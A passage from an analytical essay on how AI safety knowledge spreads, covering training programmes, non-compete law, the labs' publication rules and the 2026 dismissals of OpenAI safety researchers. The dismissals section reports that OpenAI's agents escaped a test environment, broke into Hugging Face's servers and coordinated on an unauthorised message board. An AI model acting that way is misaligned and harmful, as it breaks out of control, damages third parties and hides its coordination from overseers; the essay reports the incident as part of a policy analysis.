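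Personal accounts in the same post show both possibilities. Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. If he would otherwise have gone into finance and stayed there, he was a new recruit to AI research. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have entered the field eventually, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that people she met at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months earlier than she otherwise would have.

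Getting someone to start earlier is worth much less than recruiting someone new. If dangerous systems are ten years away, someone who joins six months sooner adds about a twentieth as much work as someone who would otherwise never have joined. A better start can still matter for other reasons. Among the MATS alumni, 78% said a publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme, and one said the same of the founding of Apollo Research, the safety organisation in London.

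Competition for places makes it harder to tell how many people a programme adds to safety research. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. If one fellow had gone elsewhere, another applicant would have taken the place, so the programme probably adds more by training people than by persuading them to care about safety. Likewise, a graduate who joins a pretraining team does less harm if the lab had plenty of applicants, because it could have hired someone almost as good.

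MATS has a wide margin for error because eight of its graduates work in safety for every one in capabilities. Even if we assume, pessimistically, that all those in capabilities would otherwise have worked on safety, the programme can still improve the field's balance. With 34 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher in the field, it raises the proportion in safety if more than about 13% of its safety graduates would not have joined safety without it. Weighting the time lost to faster capabilities progress ten times as heavily raises this threshold to only about 16%.

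The calculation treats everyone as equally productive, so it misses the possibility that one exceptional graduate could use up that margin. If a graduate on a pretraining team had an idea that nobody else would have found, and it made all capabilities research 1% faster, offsetting it with 1% growth in safety research would take about six more researchers, or about 62 if lost time counts ten times as much.

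## How non-compete law changes the flow of knowledge

How soon a researcher can join a rival lab depends partly on where they live. Many employment contracts contain a non-compete agreement, which English courts sometimes enforce but Californian courts do not. The rules therefore differ between London and the Bay Area, the two largest centres of AI safety research.

### Why the effect could go either way

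When engineers can change employers freely, each new employer learns from work that an earlier one paid for. If a lab spends $10 million finding a better way to train its models and an engineer who knows the method joins a rival, the rival gets much of the benefit for the price of a salary. The engineer can also demand a large raise by threatening to leave, which economists call a hold-up problem. A lab that expects either outcome may spend less on research.

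Non-competes might therefore encourage research and training. The British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) cites a study that linked an average level of enforcement to 14% more training in new or better skills, compared with no enforcement.

In 1999, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that employees' freedom to move between companies had done more good than harm in Silicon Valley. The region had overtaken Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston, and AnnaLee Saxenian had credited its open business culture. Gilson thought the law had shaped that culture. California had refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, while Massachusetts enforced them. He also explained why companies would not choose such a system themselves. Each wants to keep its own engineers and hire other companies' engineers,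 so each would use non-competes if it could, and all of them would then learn less.

His case is stronger because California's rule is too old to have been adopted to please technology companies. But the two regions differed in many other ways, and we can't tell from a single success story which difference mattered.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of the argument in 2006, using American survey data on how often people changed employers. College-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Clusters elsewhere in California had similar rates to Silicon Valley, which suggests the cause was state law rather than something peculiar to the Valley. In other industries, however, Californians changed employers no more often than people in other states. The law may increase movement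 only where people already have a reason to change employers, as they did in the computer industry. The study measured job moves, not inventions, so it doesn't show whether the extra movement made anyone more inventive.

### What happened when states tightened their laws

Later studies compare the same state before and after a change in its law, which removes the effect of lasting differences between states, such as climate or universities. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses the changes that American states made between 1991 and 2014. Most came from precedent-setting court rulings. A judge settling a dispute between a company and a former employee is unlikely to be reacting to the state's patent figures, so the timing of these changes is close to accidental.

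In the December 2024 revision, an average tightening of non-compete law reduced a state's citation-weighted patents by 16% to 18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. The number of top patents fell by at least as much as the number of other patents.

When non-compete law tightened, companies spent more on research and other intangible investment, as the hold-up argument predicts, but they produced fewer patents, probably because inventors changed jobs less and knowledge spread less. Patents that drew on another American company's work fell twice as much as patents that didn't, and patenting fell most in the technologies where job moves fell most. Part of that last pattern may come from the data, because patent records show a move only after an inventor has filed patents at both companies. But Johnson and colleagues also found less job-changing among workers in innovative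 industries generally.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, reached a similar result from 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016. They scored each state's law from 0 to 1 based on seven questions. The average change was 0.09, far smaller than the difference between a state that bans non-competes and one that readily enforces them. An average tightening reduced corporate patenting by 13%.

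Reinmuth and Rockall's clearest example is Ohio, where the state's Supreme Court ruled in March 2004 that an employer could bind existing staff to a non-compete simply by continuing to employ them. They compared Ohio with a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble it before the ruling. After the ruling, patenting and moves between employers within Ohio both fell behind the mixture.

In more recent figures from Reinmuth and Rockall, patenting fell by an average of about 14% within five years. It fell by 32% in young fields, including many in software, and by about 13% in older ones. The share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31% overall and by 64% at companies that had taken venture capital. AI is a young field with many venture-backed companies, so the average effect may understate how much knowledge non-competes hold back there.

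Both research teams considered whether companies had kept inventing but stopped patenting, since a company that worries less about staff leaving might prefer to keep an invention secret. Johnson and colleagues found that patents also fell in drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can copy a finished product. Reinmuth and Rockall looked for a shift away from patents on manufacturing processes, which are easier to hide than products, and found none. These checks are reasonably convincing for ordinary industries, but less so for the frontier labs, which seldom patent their best methods.

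The studies differ on start-ups. Johnson and colleagues found that tighter laws led to fewer new businesses, while Reinmuth and Rockall, using different government data, found no clear change. Neither result is strong evidence about AI labs, which need far more money than most new businesses. The studies also aren't fully independent checks on each other, since both cover many of the same years and measure the law with scores derived from the same legal scholar's work.

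### Fewer patents, or patents somewhere else

A fall in one state's patents would matter much less if the inventors had taken their ideas to another state. One might suspect they did, given the stories of engineers who left Massachusetts to start companies in California.

To test whether companies had merely moved their research to other states, Johnson and colleagues counted patents nationwide for each type of technology. For example, states that later tightened their laws might produce 60% of patents for one type of engine but only 5% for a type of lens. If companies merely moved their research, neither national total would change. In the real data, technologies with a larger share of patents from the tightening states lost more patents nationally. The estimates imply that an average tightening in every state would reduce patenting in a typical technology by 23%, compared with 18.4% within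 a state that tightened alone.

When one state tightened its non-compete law, companies with inventors in several states also patented less in their other states. If work had simply relocated, patenting in those states would have risen. The result also suggests that a non-compete in London could slow colleagues in California who would have built on a new recruit's work.

Reinmuth and Rockall found that after a state tightened non-compete enforcement, inventors moved less within the state, but moves to other states did not rise meaningfully. An earlier study by Matt Marx and colleagues found that more inventors left Michigan after it began to enforce non-competes. Some inventors do leave, but too few to explain the national losses.

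### Moves into other industries

Inventors can also avoid a non-compete by joining a company that does not compete with their old one. *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation Across Product Markets* (Mueller) covers about 600,000 American inventors between 1976 and 2018, and nine cases in which a state tightened its non-compete law. After a state tightened its law, an extra 1.5 in every 100 inventors changed industry each year, an increase of 35%. The effect appeared only at employers that relied on non-competes, which is good evidence that the contracts caused it.

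These inventors went on to produce less valuable patents than those who stayed. Their expertise also matched their new employer's technology about 20% less closely than that of people who changed industry freely. The comparison with those who stayed is weaker evidence of causation because people chose whether to leave, although the two groups had looked almost identical until then.

In AI, the effect of a non-compete depends heavily on which jobs it leaves open. A capabilities engineer who cannot join a rival lab for a year might go to a hedge fund or a safety organisation. By Mueller's measures, a move to safety could look like wasted talent, since safety organisations file few patents. But it would help safety far more than it hurt capabilities. Ten engineers would add about 1.6% to a safety field of 620 people and remove about 0.05% of the 20,900 research and engineering staff at the large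 AI companies. Nobody has shown that non-competes have sent engineers into safety research, and better pay elsewhere would attract many of them first.

Mueller found no effect when states loosened their non-compete laws. People who argue that weaker non-competes would raise innovation often infer this from what happened when states tightened their laws, and Mueller's result is one reason to be careful about that inference.

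### The rules for AI researchers now

California bans non-compete agreements, so an engineer can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. In 2023, it extended the ban to agreements signed outside the state.

In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–2 to ban non-competes nationwide, but a federal court in Texas set the ban aside that August. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and opened a public inquiry instead. State law therefore still determines whether non-competes are enforceable. The federal ban would have changed almost nothing for labs in San Francisco, because California already bans non-competes.

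In Britain, a non-compete is enforceable only if the employer can show that it is reasonable. A worker who challenges one in court risks paying the employer's legal costs, so even a weak clause can keep people in their jobs. According to the Department for Business and Trade, about five million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months. The Competition and Markets Authority found that more than 40% of workers in information technology and in professional and scientific services believed they had one.

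TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) summarises a Business Insider report on the company's non-competes. Staff on projects such as Gemini, the company's main family of models, often had to wait six months before joining a rival, and some senior researchers had to wait a year on full pay. One former employee called a year "forever in AI". heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* adds that the length depended partly on how important the person was to the company. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes "selectively". The details come from anonymous former staff, and the company may have changed its terms since.

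Researchers at Google DeepMind could still leave for rivals, but the wait imposed by their non-competes could make their knowledge less useful by the time they arrived. The wait mostly slows knowledge leaving Google DeepMind, because OpenAI may have to wait a year for someone from London, while Google DeepMind can hire an OpenAI engineer from San Francisco at once. Some British staff were reportedly considering a move to California to escape their contracts. If enough of them went, the restrictions would make the Bay Area's clusters larger.

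### Britain's proposed reform

Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised a law on 9 October 2026 to stop non-competes from hindering hiring by start-ups and growing companies, after a campaign that included AI companies. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, reports that Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind staff, had published an open letter the month before, signed by 20 founders who wanted an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave.

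The government has not said how the law will work. The speech gave no scope or timetable, and financial firms are lobbying against a full ban (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget did little to clarify the plans, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

The details of non-compete rules matter a great deal for AI researchers. The table shows how long a senior researcher with an enforceable 12-month clause would have to wait before joining a competitor under different rules, assuming the researcher earns more than any salary threshold the government is likely to choose.

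| Rule | Wait before joining a large rival lab | Wait before joining a start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | 12 months | 12 months |
| Ban below a salary threshold only | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three-month limit | 3 months | 3 months |
| Exemption for start-ups and growing firms | 12 months | None |
| Full ban | None | None |

The Competition and Markets Authority recommends banning non-competes for workers paid below a salary threshold and limiting how long they can last for workers paid more. Only the time limit would matter for most AI researchers. One reading of Burnham's promise is that start-ups would be exempt. That exemption would help small AI companies learn from Google DeepMind, but it might not help a safety charity or a researcher who wants to join Anthropic's safety team.

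### Garden leave and other substitutes

A full ban might not shorten the wait either. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that companies will respond with more garden leave, which keeps a departing employee on the payroll but away from work. A lab could replace a 12-month non-compete with a 12-month notice period and keep its secrets for just as long. The main difference would be that the lab had to pay the employee during the wait. Google DeepMind reportedly does this already, so the change might matter little to it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said the government will also look at long notice periods.

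Replacing non-competes with garden leave could be worse for safety than keeping them. A non-compete blocks only work for a competitor, so it may allow someone to join a university or a government institute immediately. A person on garden leave is still an employee and normally cannot work for anyone else. A safety researcher who wanted to join the AI Security Institute could therefore face a delay that a non-compete would not have caused.

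Companies can also use pay to enforce restrictions on former staff. Freshfields, a law firm, expects some to make bonuses and share awards depend on compliance. Shares can make up much of a lab researcher's wealth, so the risk of losing them could deter a move even without a court case. But a condition that covered only moves to competitors would not penalise someone who joined a charity.

The Department for Business and Trade also warns that employers might restrict information inside the company if they could not stop people from leaving. A lab might then share its newest training methods only with the engineers who use them. This would protect the methods from rivals, but safety staff would learn less from working in the same company. Freer movement between labs could therefore weaken one of the main benefits of co-location within them.

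### Trade-secret suits

Where non-competes can't be enforced, a company can still sue a former employee for taking trade secrets, which are valuable information it has made reasonable efforts to protect. In the technology industry's best-known case, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski in 2017 of taking about 14,000 files before he started a company that Uber bought. The judge barred him from Uber's work on laser sensors, and Uber settled in 2018 with about $245 million of its own shares.

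AI labs have since brought similar cases. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order had much the same effect on Li as a non-compete, which California would not have enforced. xAI then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. The judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because xAI had alleged too little wrongdoing by OpenAI, as opposed to the employees.

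Trade-secret suits are a poor substitute for a non-compete when knowledge is tacit and exists only in someone's head. Courts in some American states can stop a person from taking a job if they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. California's courts reject that argument and generally want evidence that the person took or used a secret, such as a record of copied files. An engineer who remembers that a certain kind of training run tends to fail is therefore much safer from a lawsuit than one who downloads the results.

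Lawsuits are expensive, so labs have most reason to sue over model designs and training methods that could earn a rival money. They have less reason to sue a safety researcher who takes a general idea for a better test to another organisation. But a list of failures from a lab's internal safety tests could also be a trade secret, and fear of a lawsuit might stop a former employee from discussing it even if the lab never intended to sue.

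### Which field waits longer

The studies of state law count all patents and do not separate AI from other software, or safety research from capabilities research. Any conclusion about whether non-competes slow safety or capabilities research more is therefore an inference from the contracts and from what researchers know.

It is unclear from the reports on Google DeepMind whether its safety staff have the same non-compete terms as other researchers. If the length of a non-compete depends on a person's role and importance, it probably varies widely among safety staff. Someone who trains Gemini to refuse dangerous requests knows a lot about how Google improves its models after the main training run. A rival would value that knowledge, whereas a researcher working on the theory of how to supervise future systems has less to give away. Safety staff do not seem to be exempt from the company's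 other contract terms. Researchers there have asked it to remove a clause against criticising the company so that they can speak about AI risks, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

Whether a non-compete can be enforced depends as much on the next employer as on the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors of Google DeepMind, even if the new job is in safety. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government and sells no models, so a British court would probably see little reason to stop someone from joining it. METR does not sell models either, although it works with Google's rivals. Goodfire is harder to classify because it sells tools for understanding and changing models. LawZero is a charity, but it is trying to build its own AI system.

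Safety researchers often cross these boundaries during their careers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their work before joining OpenAI, which later dismissed them. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the AI Security Institute and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research. Under a non-compete like Google DeepMind's, Korbak might have had to wait up to a year before moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. Wang and Balesni came from organisations with less commercial reason to restrict such moves. Non-competes may therefore delay moves between labs' safety teams while leaving moves to and from independent organisations mostly free.

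By contrast, most jobs that use a capabilities researcher's skills are at companies that compete with the old employer. This suggests that an ordinary non-compete slows capabilities research more than safety research. To see how much this matters, suppose every lab used such terms and they kept 5% of the covered researchers from working at any given time. In the earlier example, safety research needs another 15 years of work and dangerous systems are ten years away.

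| Who has to wait | Years until dangerous systems | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 67% |
| Capabilities researchers only | 10.5 | 70% |
| Both | 10.5 | 67% |
| Safety researchers only | 10 | 63% |

If both groups wait, safety researchers complete the same share of their work, while treaty negotiators gain about six months. So non-competes could be bad for innovation, as the patent studies find, and still be useful to people who think society needs more time to prepare.

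The table counts only the work that people miss while they wait out a non-compete, but their knowledge also loses value during that time. Suppose knowledge about how to train the best models loses half its value every six months, and safety knowledge loses half every two years. After a year, a capabilities researcher would bring a new employer 25% of the original value and a safety researcher about 71%. These rates are guesses, but capabilities knowledge plausibly loses value faster, because a trick for training this year's model may be useless next year, while a lesson about how models learn to hide their reasoning could apply to several generations of models.

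Some safety knowledge goes out of date just as fast. A researcher who joins METR after a year of garden leave from Google DeepMind knows how the company tested last year's models and which managers took warnings seriously then. By the time METR can use that knowledge, the company may have new models, tests and managers. Independent organisations need recent knowledge most when they are investigating a particular lab, so a long delay could remove much of the reason to hire its former staff.

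The real effect is much smaller than the one shown in the table, because California's labs cannot use non-competes and their staff keep exchanging knowledge. Google DeepMind's non-compete terms may mostly protect its own competitive position. Even if so, the company could reduce the harm to safety by letting staff join governments, universities and independent testers immediately. It would lose little commercially, since none of these sells a competing model. An exemption for safety jobs at rival labs would be riskier, because the same person could soon be improving the rival's products.

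## How publication rules change the flow of knowledge

Contracts and lawsuits can delay a researcher's move to another lab, but every lab can read a paper the day it is published. How much researchers gain from working near each other therefore depends on what each field publishes.

### Open and closed fields

If both fields publish everything promptly, a safety researcher in Nairobi can read the same results as one in Berkeley. The Berkeley researcher may hear of them a few weeks sooner and can ask which experiments failed, so proximity adds only speed and tacit knowledge. When researchers in a field keep their results private, other people can learn them only from those who did the work.

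| | Labs publish capabilities research | Labs withhold capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers publish | Proximity adds speed and tacit knowledge for both fields | Every lab can use safety results at any distance, but safety researchers need access to a lab to learn how the newest models work |
| Safety researchers withhold | Distant safety researchers can study the labs' methods but not each other's work, and labs need contacts to get safety ideas | Both fields depend on contact, and distant researchers learn little |

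The frontier labs are closest to the top right cell, since they publish a good deal of safety research and keep most of their best training methods secret.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a meeting in the model saves the listener's field five days of work if the research is unpublished, but only one day if a paper has already supplied most of the knowledge.

| Who publishes | Saved for safety per meeting | Saved for capabilities per meeting | v_C / v_S |
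|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields | 1 day | 1 day | 1 |
| Safety only | 5 days | 1 day | 0.2 |
| Capabilities only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 |
| Neither | 5 days | 5 days | 1 |

When there are ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, meetings help safety proportionally more than capabilities in all four cases, and the gap is widest when only safety researchers publish. But lab staff are often not allowed to discuss unpublished work with outsiders, so the five days saved for safety are realistic mainly for safety researchers who work at a lab or have a formal agreement with one.

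Being the smaller field gives safety an advantage in meetings but not in papers, because a published method can speed up both fields by the same percentage. Someone could therefore want more contact between the fields and fewer safety papers without contradiction.

### What the labs release

The best-documented rules are Google DeepMind's. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts a Financial Times report from that April, which described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer now.

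The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was changing its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, the company withheld work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Papers about a model's weaknesses are often safety papers. If the researchers are right, DeepMind withholds safety research that could embarrass it or start a quarrel with a rival, as well as capabilities research.

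In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing safety research more important. The following year it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller, less capable version. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, training data and details of the training method, citing both competition and safety. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever's prediction that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise. It also notes other observers' less flattering explanation that labs became secretive just as their models became commercially valuable.

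Anthropic set out a similar division in 2023, saying it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. Neither company seems to have published detailed rules on who approves a paper or how long approval takes, so outsiders can't tell how closely the companies follow these statements.

### What paper counts can show

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

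| Lab | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google | 969 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

The citation figures are rough. For example, the InstructGPT paper has about 13,000 citations, but the data include only an earlier version with none. Adding the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

When papers aren't divided among employers, 18% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 13% of the universities' papers. The 18% is three times the share of research computing that Anthropic estimated it used for safety in one week of July 2026. One reason may be that labs release safety work more readily than capabilities work. Another is that Strauss and colleagues used a broad definition that covers bias and product reliability. Like Finke's count of the labs' posts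 and papers, these percentages can't measure effort.

Publication seems to have declined before the press reported DeepMind's embargo. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that it fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They suspect that deliberate secrecy and the lab's new responsibility for Gemini both contributed.

Conference papers show a similar pattern. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of papers funded by industry grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell by 14%, which leaves it at about a tenth. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has also fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Either secrecy or faster growth in papers from universities would explain both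 falls.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better use of human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only one involved deliberately creating a misaligned model to study it, and none dealt with controlling an AI system that its developers don't trust. The labs have since published more of this work, including Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective.

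The largest group of papers was thus on a subject that also improves products. Labs could be choosing safety research with commercial uses, but they could also be keeping other safety research private. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons to withhold it: a rival could use the results, a foreign government could learn from them, or attackers could find out how a safeguard works. Some researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

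### Whether DeepMind's rules drove people away

Zeki, the company that tracks AI workers, has suggested that the tighter rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. Nolan reports that Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, linked the timing of the rules to the fall in the lab's ratio of arrivals to departures.

Researchers value publishing. In a 2004 study of job offers to biologists, the economist Scott Stern found that employers who let scientists publish tended to pay them less, which suggests that scientists will give up income to publish. AI researchers also need papers to show other employers what they can do, especially if their best work went into a secret model.

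But DeepMind changed in several other ways at about the same time. Google merged it with another research group in April 2023 and shifted its focus to products. Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, poor morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. A former engineer said that people hired before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

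Sifted also reported low morale among researchers on long-term projects after the lab turned to products. Fortune (2026) reported that the lab had fallen behind its American rivals and had twice missed a release date for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Where the researchers went suggests that wanting to publish was not the main reason they left. About 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and Anthropic, the most common destination, says it generally keeps capabilities research private. Someone who mainly wanted to publish would have had better options. Wanting to publish is a somewhat better explanation for those who left to start their own companies, although they could also have wanted money or control over their work.

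Zeki could test its idea by comparing researchers who used to publish often with engineers who rarely did. If the rules mattered, departures should have risen more among the researchers after the embargo began. The ratios in Nolan's report cover everyone and give only the values at the start and end of the fall, so they can't separate the embargo's effect from the merger's. The rules probably contributed to some departures, but nobody has shown that they caused many.

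If researchers resigned because DeepMind delayed their papers, the embargo partly defeated its purpose. DeepMind staff in California can't be held to a non-compete, so a researcher who left could begin using a paper's ideas at a rival before the paper came out. In London, a six-month non-compete would last about as long as the embargo.

### Reasons to withhold safety research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted the best-known policy of this kind in 2018. It would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI feared that its work might help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. The policy also let researchers follow an idea without first deciding whether it would be safe to share.

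Two years later, MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had kept private. Secrecy may not have been the reason, since the problems were very hard, but it prevented outsiders from checking the work or suggesting ways past obstacles.

Tamsin Leake, an independent alignment researcher, went further in a 2024 forum post, asking people to stop publishing ideas about AI. Leake argued that almost any insight, even one into how models work, might help capabilities researchers, who outnumber alignment researchers and have far more money. Leake therefore said that alignment researchers should share their ideas only with people they trust.

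One reply compared the sizes of the two fields. If safety researchers are about as talented as capabilities researchers but less than a tenth as numerous, even moving all of them to capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%. Their safety papers should help it much less, but ending publication might slow safety research by half.

The people who disagreed pointed to RLHF, and the discussion then followed much the same lines as the one about Christiano's "under 1%" estimate.

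Christiano's estimate, adjusted for the present size of the field, implies that all safety research speeds up capabilities by about 0.3%. If dangerous systems are ten years away and withholding every safety result removed that speedup entirely, they would arrive roughly 11 days later. Safety researchers would still complete less work before then if secrecy slowed them by more than 0.3%, which is less than one working day per person each year.

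If a month of lost time counts ten times as much as a month of safety progress, the limit rises to 3%, or seven to eight working days. Secrecy could easily waste more than that. If one project in 20 repeated work that another group had already finished privately, the field would lose 5% of its work to duplication alone.

The calculation does not settle what to do with an exceptional result. Withholding a method that would bring dangerous systems forward by two months would justify a much larger loss. Researchers could publish ordinary work and hold back the few results that look most useful to labs, if they can recognise them. RLHF's usefulness to labs was partly foreseeable, since the 2017 paper gave a capabilities benefit as one of its two motives. But many safety papers could make a similar claim, and most of them never matter to a product.

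### What withholding costs

A small field has few people who can find a mistake. Wiebe found ten problems in Moretti's study of inventors because he could examine the published paper and its code. If a safety team keeps its method private and the method fails, other teams may build on the same mistake or make it independently.

Publication also lets distant researchers help. OpenAI's researchers followed up the insecure-code experiment by Betley, Evans and their colleagues within four months. If these outside researchers had told only a few friends, OpenAI's researchers, who had the best tools for studying the problem, might not have heard of it.

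If safety researchers shared their work only within a trusted circle, proximity would matter more. People usually decide whom to trust through shared projects, introductions and time spent together, so joining the circle would be much easier for a newcomer in Berkeley than for a newcomer in Nairobi. A rule meant to keep safety ideas from the labs could therefore encourage safety researchers to move closer to the labs. Some members of the circle would also change jobs and take what they had learned with them.

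### Openness, races and defence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought sharing safety methods and being open about a project's goals would probably be beneficial. He was more worried about releasing source code and scientific results that help competitors catch up.

Suppose the leading lab needs six months for safety work that doesn't improve its product. With a one-year lead, it can do this work and still finish first. If open research has cut the lead to two months, it has to choose between doing the safety work and finishing first. Bostrom's argument therefore supports publishing safety research and withholding capabilities research.

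The argument for keeping methods secret depends on the leading lab using its extra time for safety, which commercial pressure makes doubtful. Secrecy also hinders safety researchers outside the labs, who can't study methods they don't know about. Giving evaluators formal access could reduce this problem without revealing the methods to competitors.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. They asked whether attackers would find the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could use it, and whether defenders had a workable remedy. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a company can write a patch and send it to every user, but there is no comparable fix for a new way of writing persuasive propaganda.

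Their framework supports different rules for different safety results. If a researcher finds a prompt that defeats Claude's safeguards, Anthropic can repair them before the researcher publishes. If the same prompt works on a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can't recall every copy. The benefit to defenders is clearer for a test that reveals deception, although a lab could train its models to pass it.

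Similar questions apply to capabilities teams, though they are not attackers. Publishing a safety result does little harm if labs would have found it a month later or can't use it to improve a model. It does more harm if thousands of engineers can apply it immediately while safety researchers need years to turn it into protection. Large labs are unusually good at applying other people's results, which is a reason to be careful about publishing techniques that improve training, but a much weaker reason to withhold evidence that a model is dangerous.

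### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even when a lab doesn't publish, its safety staff often talk to outside experts. The limits of those conversations can be unclear, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

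On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Wang for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Sinkewicz (2026) repeats this account in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI has confirmed the dismissals but not the alleged reason.

OpenAI has said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. The company said a "thorough investigation" had established this, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

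Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers dispute this, and each gives a different account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
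- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.
- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information to the press about a model that was harder to monitor. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed, and that Wang opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. In their view, Korbak followed OpenAI's policies at the time, but the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation.

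The reported allegation about an outside safety group fits what Korbak says OpenAI told him and may fit Balesni's work with other companies, but it doesn't fit the reason Wang gives. Without OpenAI's evidence or its written rules, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke clear instructions or did what colleagues had considered normal.

The case shows that informal exchange can depend on permission that an employee can't easily prove. Korbak and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in how people see the dismissals, say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured whether employees share less, but a cautious one probably would after seeing three coworkers lose their jobs. This would hurt METR more than rival labs, which can still learn about OpenAI's methods by hiring its engineers.

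OpenAI may also have had good reason for strict limits. To explain why a model has become harder to monitor, a researcher may have to describe how the company built it, so safety information can be hard to separate from capabilities secrets. A rival could use that description, and it could reach one through METR, which works with several labs and has its own staff turnover.

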